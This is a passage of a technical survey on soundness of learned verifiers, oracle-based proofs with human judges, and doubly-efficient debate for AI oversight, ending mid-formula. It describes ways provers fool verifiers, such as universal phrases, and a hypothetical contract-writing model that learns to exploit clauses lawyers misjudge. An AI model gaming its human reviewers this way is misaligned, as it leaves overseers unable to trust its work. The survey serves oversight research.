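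Even for such a sequence, the definition would have to cover automated search. A short program can read the weights of a network of any size and adjust a text until the network accepts it. If the program runs in polynomial time, it is a uniform prover. Excluding stored answers does not make this search harder.

The restriction also excludes some of the most realistic provers. A language model with a billion 16-bit parameters holds two gigabytes of information, enough for 20 million phrases of 100 characters. Training the model against a verifier can store in those parameters whatever has fooled the verifier before. Under the definition, this model is a prover with a very long advice string.

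### Counting the false claims

Bitansky and Lin, in *One-Message Zero Knowledge and Non-Malleable Commitments*, allow a prover to store answers but limit how many false claims it can get accepted. A polynomial-time prover whose description is S bits long should be able to produce accepted proofs for at most K(S) false claims, where K is a fixed function such as K(S) = S². The prover can then do little more than store a list of false claims with a proof for each.

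The earlier system by Barak and Pass doesn't meet this condition, because the same collision works for every claim. Bitansky and Lin warn that if the system used SHA-256, a single published collision would let anyone prove any false claim. They address this by tying each solution of the hard problem to a particular claim.

In a toy version, the claims are numbered from 0 to 12, and a pair of solutions (w, w′) counts only for the claim whose number is w · w′ modulo 13. The pair (3, 5) gives 15, which is 2 modulo 13, so it helps to prove only claim 2. A prover with three stored solutions can form at most six different products, so it can support at most six false claims. The zero-knowledge guarantee also requires that a slow program be able to work backwards from any claim to a suitable pair, so the real construction uses a function that allows this.

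The construction assumes that nobody can compress collisions, meaning a program of S bits can't output many more collisions than it has room to store. Bitansky and Lin admit that this assumption isn't standard but consider it plausible for existing hash functions.

The guarantee is useful when the prover doesn't fully control which claim it has to defend. Suppose the prover's description is a million bits long, so that K(S) = S² allows it 10¹² false claims. If someone then draws a claim at random from 10³⁰ false ones, the chance that the prover can support it is at most 10⁻¹⁸, plus a negligible amount.

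This would suit learned verifiers well because it tolerates a limited number of known mistakes, but a network would not meet it if some 100-character phrase made the network accept any claim the phrase accompanied. A program that copies the claim and adds the phrase might take 2,000 bits, so K(S) = S² would allow it four million false claims. The program would get far more accepted, including all 10⁴⁰ false claims of the form "a + b = a + b + 1" with a and b below 10²⁰. A larger K doesn't solve the problem, because longer numbers give more false claims without making the program longer.

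Bitansky and Lin prevent this by design, because their verifier checks that the solution belongs to the claim. Training a network does not ensure a similar link between a claim and the phrases that make it look well supported. Gluch and colleagues cite work on universal perturbations, in which one fixed change fools a model on most inputs. The sentence about symmetry is a milder version of the imaginary phrase, limited to claims with two cases.

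A developer can at least test for such phrases. The developer could take each text that has fooled the verifier on one claim, adapt it to a thousand other false claims, and count how many the verifier accepts. If nearly all the texts worked on only one claim, the findings would fit the idea of a limited list of mistakes, but the testers could still have missed a universal phrase.

### Signatures in the data

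None of these definitions explains why a learned classifier should be hard to fool. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) show that it can be, by constructing learning problems in which a classifier resists computationally bounded attackers but not unbounded ones.

They define the attack as a game. A challenger trains a classifier, draws a fresh example with its correct label and gives both to the attacker. The attacker may change a limited number of the example's bits, and wins if the classifier mislabels the changed example without reporting tampering. A stored answer is of little use because the attacker must start from an example it couldn't have known in advance.

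The construction starts from any classifier that small changes can fool. Suppose it sorts pictures of 10,000 bits, and flipping 20 well-chosen bits makes it err. The process that generates the data attaches to each picture a 256-bit signature and the public key for checking that signature. It writes the key in an error-correcting code, so the key remains readable even if someone changes up to 400 bits. The new classifier checks the signature first. If the check fails, it reports tampering, and otherwise it gives the old classifier's answer.

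Let the attacker change up to 300 bits.

- If it changes only the signature, the picture and its label stay the same, so it gains nothing.
- If it changes the picture, it needs a new valid signature, and producing one without the secret key is infeasible for a limited attacker.
- If it tries to substitute a key of its own, 300 changes are too few to overcome the error-correcting code.

An unlimited attacker flips the 20 bits and tries every possible signature until one matches. This takes at most 276 changes, so the attack succeeds. Against limited attackers, the new classifier's error rate is barely higher than the old one's on unaltered pictures. Garg and colleagues also give a version for classifiers that must always answer and can't report tampering. Limited attackers almost never succeed against this version, but unlimited ones make it wrong about half the time.

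A converse also holds. If the examples can be generated efficiently and computationally limited attackers do worse than unlimited ones by more than a negligible amount, then it is possible to efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a satisfying assignment that no efficient algorithm can find. Nobody has proved that such formulas exist, so a proof that a real classifier has this kind of robustness would have to rely on an unproved assumption or settle a famous open problem.

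Limiting an attacker's computation doesn't always protect a classifier. Garg and colleagues report an earlier result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that when the parts of an input are statistically independent, an attacker who may change a small share of them can find a successful attack in polynomial time. It is an open question whether natural tasks such as image recognition are more like this case or the one with signatures.

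The signature construction is unlikely to help with ordinary prose. It works because an honest source produces each example and the attacker can alter only a small part of it, but a cheating prover writes the whole argument. In the picture example, an attacker who controlled the whole example could create its own pair of keys and sign any picture.

A learned verifier would need some feature of correct arguments that is infeasible to produce for a false claim. Prose has no obvious feature of this kind. For example, writing "the other case follows by symmetry" takes the same effort whether or not the symmetry exists. Having a trusted expert sign only the correct arguments would leave the verifier's work to the expert, and the signature would show only who had approved the text.

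### When hardness helps the attacker

The verifier's computation is limited too, and an attacker can exploit this. Gluch and colleagues give an example based on public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Each natural input contains a public key, a bit y, and an encryption of y. The correct label is the encrypted bit, which a model easily learns to predict by copying the visible y. The attacker encrypts y but replaces the visible y with an independent random bit. A model with unlimited computation could still decrypt the label, but every efficient model is wrong about half the time on the attacker's inputs, and none can tell them from natural ones.

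This is called a transferable attack because one attacking procedure fools every defender of limited size without seeing the defender's model. If the task were fixed, a circuit could store all the correct labels, so in the definitions the task is drawn at random and both sides learn about it only from examples.

Their main theorem for classification concerns a budget S and any task that a circuit of size somewhat below √S can learn. At least one of the following exists:

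- an attacker of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or
- a defender of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S.

The proof treats the contest as a game between all small attackers and all small defenders. One side has a good mixed strategy, which is a random choice among circuits. A mixture of only a few circuits is nearly as good, and the larger budget is enough to run it.

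Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, had earlier proved a version with a third possibility, a hidden watermark by which the owner can recognise a model. They draw from it the rule of thumb that, against an attacker with computing budget T, a defender with budget T² can build a defence if one exists under their assumptions. For example, an attack of 10¹² operations takes 17 minutes on a machine that performs a billion per second. Ignoring constant factors, the defence could need 10²⁴ operations, which would take a million such machines 32 years.

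Accepting or rejecting an argument is a classification task, so in principle these theorems could apply to learned verifiers. But the defence they guarantee is much weaker than soundness. It limits only the average error over a batch of inputs, and the defender may get the attacker's inputs wrong as long as it flags them at a different rate from natural ones. With one choice of constants that Gluch and colleagues list, the defender must either keep its error on the attacker's inputs to about 25 per cent or flag them at a rate that differs from the natural one by only 0.005 percentage points. This would do little to stop a prover that needs only one false claim accepted.

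For tasks simple enough to have bounded VC dimension, the 2024 paper gives a defence that works even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidate classifiers can label in every possible way. It is finite for any network of fixed size, but for large networks it is so high that bounds based on it are weak. Other work shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient checks can't always detect a harmful input or a flaw hidden in a model.

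Gluch and colleagues also ask whether a defender does better if it isn't limited to a fixed published model. They construct a task in which each input records progress through a long step-by-step computation, and a correct answer must advance that computation. The attacker feeds the published model its own answers until the model fails to advance any further. It then encrypts the input on which the model failed, so that the model can't detect that it is unusual. Every fixed model within the stated limits fails in this way. A defender that may compute after seeing the input succeeds by continuing from the point the attacker reached. If training took a million steps, a thousand more are enough, up to constant factors.

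This advantage depends on the task having many correct answers. In a classification task each input has only one, so if the later computation disagrees with the published model, at least one of them is wrong. The defender can therefore publish the later computation as part of its rule for flagging suspicious inputs. Gluch and colleagues conclude that no comparable gap exists for classification. In their model, a verifier that only accepts or rejects gains no such advantage from waiting to see the argument before deciding how to check it.

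## Human judgement as a black box: which guarantees survive

Sum-check and Kilian's protocol prove claims about calculations, in which every step follows a rule that both parties can write down. Reviewing a contract or a body of research also involves calculation, such as adding up liabilities or counting the studies that found an effect. But only a person can judge whether a clause is fair to a tenant, or whether two studies measured the same thing.

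Chen and colleagues give the example of training a language model to write long legal contracts. A person would have to read a whole contract to produce a single training label, which is far too expensive. In an interactive proof, the model would do most of this work and the person would answer only a few questions.

### Oracles and relativising theorems

Complexity theory represents human judgement as an oracle O, a black box that answers a question in one step. Everyone can ask it questions, but nobody can see how it reaches its answers. The same model covers a database too large for the verifier to read, such as the web. An oracle-aided computation is an ordinary circuit with extra gates that each send a question to O and output the answer.

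A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party is given access to the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. The inclusion IP ⊆ PSPACE relativises because the algorithm that goes through every possible conversation can also consult the oracle. The reverse inclusion, PSPACE ⊆ IP, relies on sum-check, which requires access to the computation's internal steps.

In the earlier sum-check example, the verifier finished by evaluating a polynomial at the point (3, 5, 4), which it could do because it had the formula. Now suppose that part of the formula is O(x₁, x₂), a lawyer's opinion of a clause that may or may not have each of two features. The lawyer can answer for the four combinations of 0 and 1. Asking about a clause that has the first feature "to degree 3" makes no sense. The verifier could instead use the simplest polynomial that agrees with the four real answers, which gives

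O(3, 5) = 8·O(0, 0) + 3·O(0, 1) + O(1, 0) + 2·O(1, 1) modulo 13.

But this takes all four answers. With 100 features, it would take about 10³⁰.

A cleverer protocol can't get around this in general. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor et al., 1992) proves that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 relative to an oracle O whose yes-or-no answers come from coin tosses. The test case is the claim that O answers yes to an odd number of the 2ⁿ bit strings of length n. An algorithm with little memory can check this claim by asking about each string in turn and storing the parity in a single bit. But a polynomial-time verifier can ask about only a tiny share of the strings, so there is some string q that it rarely asks about.

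Flipping the answer to q makes the true claim false. A prover that behaves as before still succeeds unless the verifier queries q, which happens with probability below 1/3. If the verifier accepted the true claim with probability above 2/3, it therefore accepts the false one with probability above 1/3, which is more than the definition allows. The two classes are equal for some other oracles, such as one that solves every problem in PSPACE.

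Chen and colleagues quote a 2025 claim by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The argument is that the judge in AI oversight is ultimately a person. People can answer questions, but nobody can write them out as circuits or evaluate them at a point like (3, 5), so a protocol that requires either can't use them as judges.

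This is a good rule for tasks that depend on human judgement, but too broad for all of AI safety. Self-proving models and formal proof checkers need no human oracle once someone has written a sound verifier. A learned verifier is an intermediate case. A network with known weights is an explicit circuit, so a server could use the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues to prove that the network accepted a certain text. A client could then check this without running the network, but the proof would not show that the experts who labelled the training data would have accepted the text.

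### When one answer decides the verdict

Suppose a lawyer answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about a contract, and the contract passes if the number of yes answers is odd. This rule is unrealistic, but it makes the verdict as sensitive as possible to the lawyer's answers, because changing any one answer reverses the verdict.

Suppose the lawyer would answer yes 501 times, so the contract passes and an honest prover always convinces the verifier. Now suppose the lawyer changes their mind about one randomly chosen clause, so that the contract should fail. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program as if the lawyer still held the old opinion. The verifier can detect this only by asking the lawyer about that clause. If it asks k of the 1,000 questions, it misses the change and accepts with probability at least 1 − k/1,000. A soundness error of 1 per cent therefore requires at least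 990 questions, and an error of zero requires all 1,000.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a general version of this. For any t, there are t-step computations with a random oracle that no verifier can check with substantially fewer than t questions to the oracle. This holds even if the verifier and the prover exchange many messages, and even if soundness only has to hold against provers with limited computation.

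Limiting the prover's computation doesn't help here, because a cheating prover can do the same work as an honest one and alter one answer. In Kilian's protocol, it would have to find hash collisions. Barbara and colleagues also show that the short messages of Kilian's protocol are impossible in this setting. To show that some written proof would pass a t-step check with a random oracle, the prover may have to send a number of bits proportional to t, even if the verifier can ask far more than t questions.

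A random oracle is an extreme case, since no answer gives any information about another. The theorem therefore does not rule out protocols that assume more about how the computation uses the answers or how the answers relate to one another, and Chen and colleagues try both kinds of assumption.

### Robust computations

A computation that asks ℓ questions is ε-robust if, for every input, changing up to εℓ of the answers does not change the verdict. If a changed answer leads to different questions later, only the answers changed directly count towards the limit.

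A literature review might call a treatment effective if, in a reader's judgement, more than half of 1,000 studies support it. Reversing that verdict takes 200 changed answers if 700 studies support the treatment, but only five if 505 do. Robustness is defined over every input, so this rule is robust only if near-ties can't occur.

Robustness makes spot checks useful. An ε-robust computation reaches the right verdict if at most a share ε of the answers are false, so the checks only need to detect a larger share. If the share is larger, q random checks all miss the false answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. For ε = 5 per cent and 90 checks, this is about 1 per cent, whether the computation involves a thousand questions or a million.

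Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a verdict that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. They suggest that rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

Their example shows how hard this can be. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses are. One false answer can then hide a ruinous clause, and 90 random checks find it only 9 per cent of the time. If nine people judge each clause, there are 9,000 answers, but a prover can still hide the ruinous clause by falsifying five of the nine answers about it. Finding at least one of those five with 99 per cent probability takes about 5,400 checks, even if the verifier never checks the same answer twice. Asking one person about every clause takes only 1,000 questions.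 The majority vote protects the judgement on each clause against random mistakes, but the verdict still depends on a tiny share of the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how to describe the effect of redundancy formally.

### Soundness against every prover

Spot checks are not enough by themselves. The prover must not be able to change its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. It must also show that the answers lead to the verdict and that the questions are the ones that arise in the computation.

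The statistically sound protocols use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long string. The verifier must reject any string that differs in many positions from every good string, but it may accept other bad strings. Here the string is the list of all questions and answers, and it is good if it makes the computation accept. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol runs as follows.

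1. The prover puts all ℓ questions to the oracle and writes down the list. The two parties run a proof of proximity for the claim that this list makes the computation accept. At the end, the verifier announces the positions it wants to read.
2. The prover sends the questions and answers at those positions. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.
3. The prover shows that these are the questions the computation asks at those positions. This step involves no oracle, so the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues can prove it.

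If the contract should fail, the true list makes the computation reject. Because the computation is robust, it also rejects on every list that differs from the true list in at most εℓ places. The true list is therefore far from every good list, and the proof of proximity would very probably reject it. A prover could avoid rejection only by misreporting the list's contents, which steps 2 and 3 prevent. The prover doesn't need to commit to anything, because the contract and the oracle already fix the true list.

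Real reviews often ask questions that depend on earlier answers. A reviewer might ask whether a liability cap applies and, only if it does, whether it is reasonable. Step 3 would then have to prove a claim that involves the oracle. Chen and colleagues divide the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. They then run one proof of proximity per level, from the highest level down to the lowest.

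A proof of proximity shows only that some list close to the true one fits the prover's statements. There may be many such lists, which gives the prover a new way to cheat. It could rely on one list at one level and a different one at the next.

To stop this, the prover must send a checksum for each level at the start. For example, if the true answers are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the checksum could be the sum of the answers and the sum of each answer times its position, both modulo 13, which gives 3 and 10. Changing the first answer gives 4 and 11, and changing the fourth gives 4 and 1. Two different lists that each differ from the truth in at most one answer never have the same checksum, so at most one such list fits the checksum the prover sent.

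Computing power doesn't help the prover here, because no other nearby list has the same checksum. With a hash value, such a list may exist and is only hard to find. But the checksum is long. It needs 2r numbers to allow for r changes, so a list of a million answers with a tolerance of 5 per cent needs a checksum of 100,000 numbers.

### Soundness against limited provers

The computationally sound protocol replaces the checksums with a hash tree. The prover puts all its questions and answers into the tree and sends the root. It then uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the root commits to a list for which the computation, given the listed answers, asks exactly the listed questions and accepts. This claim doesn't involve the oracle, because the answers are already in the list. The verifier then picks 2/ε positions at random, has the prover open them, and asks the oracle those questions.

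For ε = 5 per cent this is 40 questions. If the share of false answers is too high, all 40 questions miss them with probability 13 per cent. Chen and colleagues state an overall error of at most 1/2, which repetition or more checks can lower. As in Kilian's protocol, the limit on the prover's computation holds it to one list, and the sampling bound holds against any prover.

Chen and colleagues compare the resources that all four of their protocols use. In the table, n is the length of the input, D the depth of the circuit and d the number of levels. The statistical protocols have a soundness error of 2^−σ. The entries leave out constants, logarithmic factors and factors for the length of questions and cryptographic keys.

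| Soundness | Assumption | Questions may depend on earlier answers | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | ε-robust computation | No | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
| Statistical | ε-robust computation | Yes | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Computational | ε-robust computation | Yes | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Fixed number |
| Computational | Low-degree oracle | Yes | n | 1 | Logarithmic |

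A review might have a million questions in 10 levels, a circuit of depth 100, an input of length 10,000 and a tolerance of 5 per cent. With σ = 1, the formulas give the verifier about 50 million steps for statistical soundness and 10,000 for computational soundness. Moving from statistical to computational soundness also reduces the rounds from about 1,000 to a few, but it reduces the questions to the oracle only from 200 to 20.

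So computational soundness mainly saves machine time and messages. If the oracle is a lawyer, the lawyer's time is likely to be the largest cost, and both protocols reduce the number of questions the lawyer must answer from a million to a few hundred at most. In this setting, protection against unlimited provers takes much less human effort than the difference in the verifier's running time suggests. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the statistical protocol needs about as many questions as the computational one.

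### Oracles with algebraic structure

The protocol in the last row of the table doesn't require robustness. It assumes instead that the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial over a large set of numbers, and that the oracle will answer at any point in this set.

The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F. The values of G at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the questions, and the values of F at the same points are the answers. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random number u and learns G(u) and F(u). It asks the oracle the single question G(u) and checks that the answer is F(u).

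If any answer in F is false, F differs from the polynomial of true answers. As in sum-check, two different polynomials agree at only a few points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 10 and 2¹²⁸ possible values of u, the single check fails to detect the error with probability about 3 × 10⁻³².

This is consistent with the impossibility result. Barbara and colleagues explain that their proof needs two oracles that differ in only a few places but call for opposite verdicts. Two different low-degree polynomials, however, differ almost everywhere. *Algebrization* had already shown that IP = PSPACE remains true with an oracle if the verifier may consult a low-degree extension of it, a polynomial that agrees with the oracle on all ordinary questions.

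Any database has such an extension, so Chen and colleagues propose the protocol for claims about large datasets. Someone the verifier trusts would still have to compute the extension at the random point, and the value there can depend on every entry. If the oracle is a person, the protocol fails for the same reason as sum-check, because G(u) is almost never a question anyone could understand. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

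### When the judge is wrong

All four protocols treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so a reported answer counts as false only if it differs from what the oracle would reply. If the lawyer misreads a clause, an honest prover reports the misreading and the verifier's check confirms it. The protocols also need a written procedure that fixes which questions to ask and how the answers determine the verdict. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks for which nobody can write such a procedure.

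A robust protocol can tolerate some human error. Suppose a review has a fixed list of questions and tolerates wrong answers to 5 per cent of them, and the lawyer is wrong about 3 per cent of the questions. The prover's false answers must then stay below 2 per cent, and detecting a larger share with 99 per cent probability takes 228 random checks, compared with 90 for a 5 per cent limit.

The 3 per cent must refer to the questions in this particular review, which the prover can influence. In the contract example, the model writes the contract and so decides which clauses the lawyer judges. Suppose lawyers misjudge only 1 per cent of ordinary clauses, mostly those with double negatives and long chains of cross-references. A model rewarded for approved contracts may learn to write 30 per cent of its clauses this way. If it then reports every opinion truthfully, all 90 checks will pass, as would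 90,000, because the lawyer who answers the checks makes the same mistakes each time.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect something similar when AI agents do safety research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

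Asking more people has the same limit as sampling one language model repeatedly, because a majority vote can't correct mistakes that the voters share. Bowkis and colleagues see a general gap here, that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Some experiments have suggested that people can oversee models with simple procedures. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work of this kind and found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so the earlier results are weak evidence that human answers will stay reliable when the prover has more knowledge than the judge.

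Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, replaces the perfect oracle with the weaker assumption that people answer wrongly on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones. In his protocol, one prover, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose any set of questions with probability at most ε under μ and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both provers have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of errors. Irving is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

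The result depends heavily on μ. Suppose a contract depends on the answers to 1,000 questions and ε is 1 per cent. If μ spreads its weight equally over only these questions, Bob may replace ten answers. If μ spreads its weight equally over a million ordinary questions, including these, he may replace 10,000 answers, including all 1,000 that matter to the contract. Alice would then lose even with a good contract. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Irving's post, using the example of claims about whether a program ever stops. The answers that bear on any one program are a tiny share of all the answers about programs, so Bob could replace them all.

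Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those trained provers lead them to. Developers can observe the second distribution directly, and using it for μ would keep Bob's allowance small. But they would then have to assume that people are right 99 per cent of the time on questions the provers selected, and provers may select questions that people get wrong.

Bob's set is also too large to write down. Irving therefore suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate starts and asking the copy, for each question, whether to replace the answer. The verifier can test the copy on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't replace answers too often. The copy would have to work out in advance which questions will matter, and Irving concedes this could be very hard.

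Dai also asked how to measure ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little, though he says this option "isn't amazing". That procedure shows how much error the system can guard against while still making progress, which may be less than people actually make. Comparison with expert teams measures error but misses any mistake that the experts share with the judge.

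## Doubly-efficient debate: bounded honest debaters, unbounded dishonest ones

If one false answer among a thousand can reverse a verdict, a verifier facing a single prover must ask the oracle nearly all thousand questions. A second prover competing against the first could point to the false answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through such contests, with the provers called debaters and the verifier called a judge.

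### One line through a tree of arguments

The original game is zero-sum. Two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line through a huge tree of possible arguments and leaves out others, such as those about beaches or the weather. If both debaters play well, the result is still evidence about the whole tree. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is Irving and colleagues' central claim. They say experiments must show where it holds.

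Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits and a network as judge, which saw only six pixels of each image. One search program argued for the true digit and another for a false one, taking turns to reveal pixels. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits from random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the debates. This fell to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest program didn't have to name its false digit in advance.

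In the theory, a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge. If Alice makes one statement and Bob one reply, Alice can win exactly when there is a statement that the judge accepts for every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate decides every problem in PSPACE.

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Bob makes her split the count. She says that 1–8 contains four primes, which is true, and that 9–16 contains three, which is false. Bob picks 9–16, and Alice has to place the extra prime in 9–12 or 13–16, then in one pair of numbers, and finally on a single number, say 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

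Sum-check uses polynomials to expose a false count, but debate doesn't need them because Bob knows which half of the count is false. The judge's last question is then an ordinary question about a single item, which a person can answer. Chen and colleagues point out that the PSPACE result for debate therefore relativises, unlike the one for a single prover.

### Why the honest debater needs a limit

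The counting game works only if Bob can tell which half is false. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes of up to 200 bits takes roughly 10³⁰ steps. A real Bob would have to guess at each split, so his chance of following the error through all 200 splits would be 2⁻²⁰⁰.

A theorem is stronger if it holds against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, as with a single prover. But if the honest debater needs unlimited power too, the guarantee depends on a player that nobody can build. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call the assumption of unbounded debaters unrealistic for this purpose. Irving and colleagues present their PSPACE result only as an analogy.

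Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit the honest side. Let A be the honest debater who argues for accepting the claim x, and B the honest debater who argues against it. Both can consult the oracle O, and so can the judge. The definition has two conditions, with c > 1/2 > s:

- Completeness: for every x ∈ L and every opponent B′, the judge accepts with probability at least c after A debates B′.
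- Soundness: for every x ∉ L and every opponent A′, the judge accepts with probability at most s after A′ debates B.

In a doubly-efficient debate, the debaters A and B run in polynomial time. The judge's time is roughly proportional to the length of the input and of one question to the oracle, and the judge asks few questions, ideally a fixed number.

In doubly-efficient debate, the polynomial time limit applies only to the honest debaters, A and B. The dishonest debaters A′ and B′ may compute for as long as they like, and the theorems need no cryptographic assumption. The name is easy to misread as limiting the dishonest debaters too. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe the model as one in which the provers run in polynomial time, which could suggest that soundness covers only polynomial-time cheaters.

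| System | Honest prover | Cheating prover | Needs an honest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient interactive proof | Polynomial time | Unlimited | No |
| Kilian's argument system | Polynomial time | Limited | No |
| Original debate | Unlimited | Unlimited | Yes |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial time | Unlimited | Yes |

Completeness is also more demanding than with a single prover, because A must withstand every false objection an opponent could raise.

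### Cross-examination

If human answers never vary, a short protocol meets the definition.

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including each question to the oracle and its answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier lines it depends on, and checks it, with a question to the oracle if necessary. Alice wins if the step is correct.

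Suppose a contract passes if a lawyer would answer yes to an odd number of 1,000 questions. Alice writes down the 1,000 answers and, after each one, whether the number of yeses is odd or even. If her verdict is wrong, at least one line is wrong. Bob repeats the computation, compares it with hers and names a wrong line, say answer 417. The judge then puts question 417 to the lawyer. If Bob is honest, the judge needs only this one question for an error of zero.

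Alice's computing power makes no difference, because she can't write a false verdict without a false step somewhere. For a computation of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The judge's time is proportional to log T times the length of a question, and the number of questions to the oracle is fixed.

The protocol gets its name from a wider rule that lets the judge and the debaters question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. With language models, this means running the model again without the earlier messages. If the rules don't allow copies and the judge must read everything, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use halving instead. Alice states the full contents of the computer's memory at the midpoint, Bob picks the half he says contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. A computation of a million steps takes 20 halvings,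 and the judge has to read the full contents of the memory at each one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge must read. For a circuit of m gates, the judge reads log₂ m bits for the address of the gate Bob disputes and three more for its output and two inputs. They estimate that an input of a million bits requires about 20 bits, roughly the minimum for any verdict that depends on the whole input. With 10¹² gates, this protocol needs 43 bits, most of them for the address, which a machine could read. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether the count stays as low with bounded debaters or human oracles.

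### When people disagree

Two lawyers may answer the same question differently, and the same lawyer may answer it differently on different days, so a realistic oracle returns yes with some probability. This randomness gives a dishonest debater a new way to cheat. If Alice reports how each chance event turned out, she can choose outcomes that are plausible one by one but almost impossible together, like 20 heads in a row. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem but left it open.

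Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) solve this problem by having Alice state the probabilities and both debaters jointly decide the outcomes. Each step adds one bit to the transcript.

1. Alice states the probability p̂ that the next bit is 1. If the step is a question to the oracle, p̂ is the probability that a person says yes.
2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
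3. The bit is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks p̂ is wrong. The judge then puts this one question to many people and decides against Alice if the share who say yes is too far from p̂. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

Suppose Alice states 0.75 and the copies pick 0.62 and 0.81. The sum is 1.43, and its fractional part, 0.43, is below 0.75, so the bit is 1. The fractional part is uniformly random if either pick is uniformly random and independent of the other, so one honest debater is enough to keep the draw fair.

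Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice is told to find the existing studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the rest statistically. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and states that a person would see a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. Bob stops the debate, and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins the whole debate if close to three quarters of them see the flaw, and Bob wins otherwise.

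Alice, rather than the researcher, can supply the instructions. She proposes a plan, justifies each step and then carries it out, and Bob may attack the justification as well as the work. The theorem also covers this case, as long as people could have checked the whole justification at length.

### How much small errors matter

Alice can still shade every probability by an amount too small for the judge to notice. Suppose a contract passes only if a lawyer approves all 1,000 of its clauses, and the lawyer approves each with probability 99.9 per cent. The contract passes with probability 37 per cent. If Alice states 99.99 per cent for each clause, the contract passes with probability 90 per cent.

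The theorem therefore requires a limit on how much such changes can affect the verdict. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of acceptance by at most Kδ. In the contract example, changing the probability of each answer by 0.0009 changes the probability of acceptance by 0.54, so K is at least 597. By contrast, a rule that picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and uses its answer as the verdict has K = 1.

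Majority rules lie in between. In a review that calls a treatment effective if most of 1,000 studies support it, K is about 25 if readers are evenly split on every study, and about 4 if each reader says yes with probability 70 per cent. The number of answers the judge needs grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. When readers are evenly split, K grows in proportion to that square root, so the protocol saves no effort however long the review is.

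### Twenty million answers

The theorem gives completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. By assumption, the computation reaches the right verdict with probability above 2/3. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up. As long as every probability Alice states is within 1/d of the truth, the debate is equivalent to running the computation with people whose judgments differ slightly. That changes the chance of acceptance by at most K/d ≤ 1/150. Errors in the debaters' estimates and in the judge's sample account for the rest of the margin.

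Repeating the debate independently about 135 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the probability of error to around 1 per cent.

When Bob stops a debate, the judge collects

r = 192 · d² · ln 100

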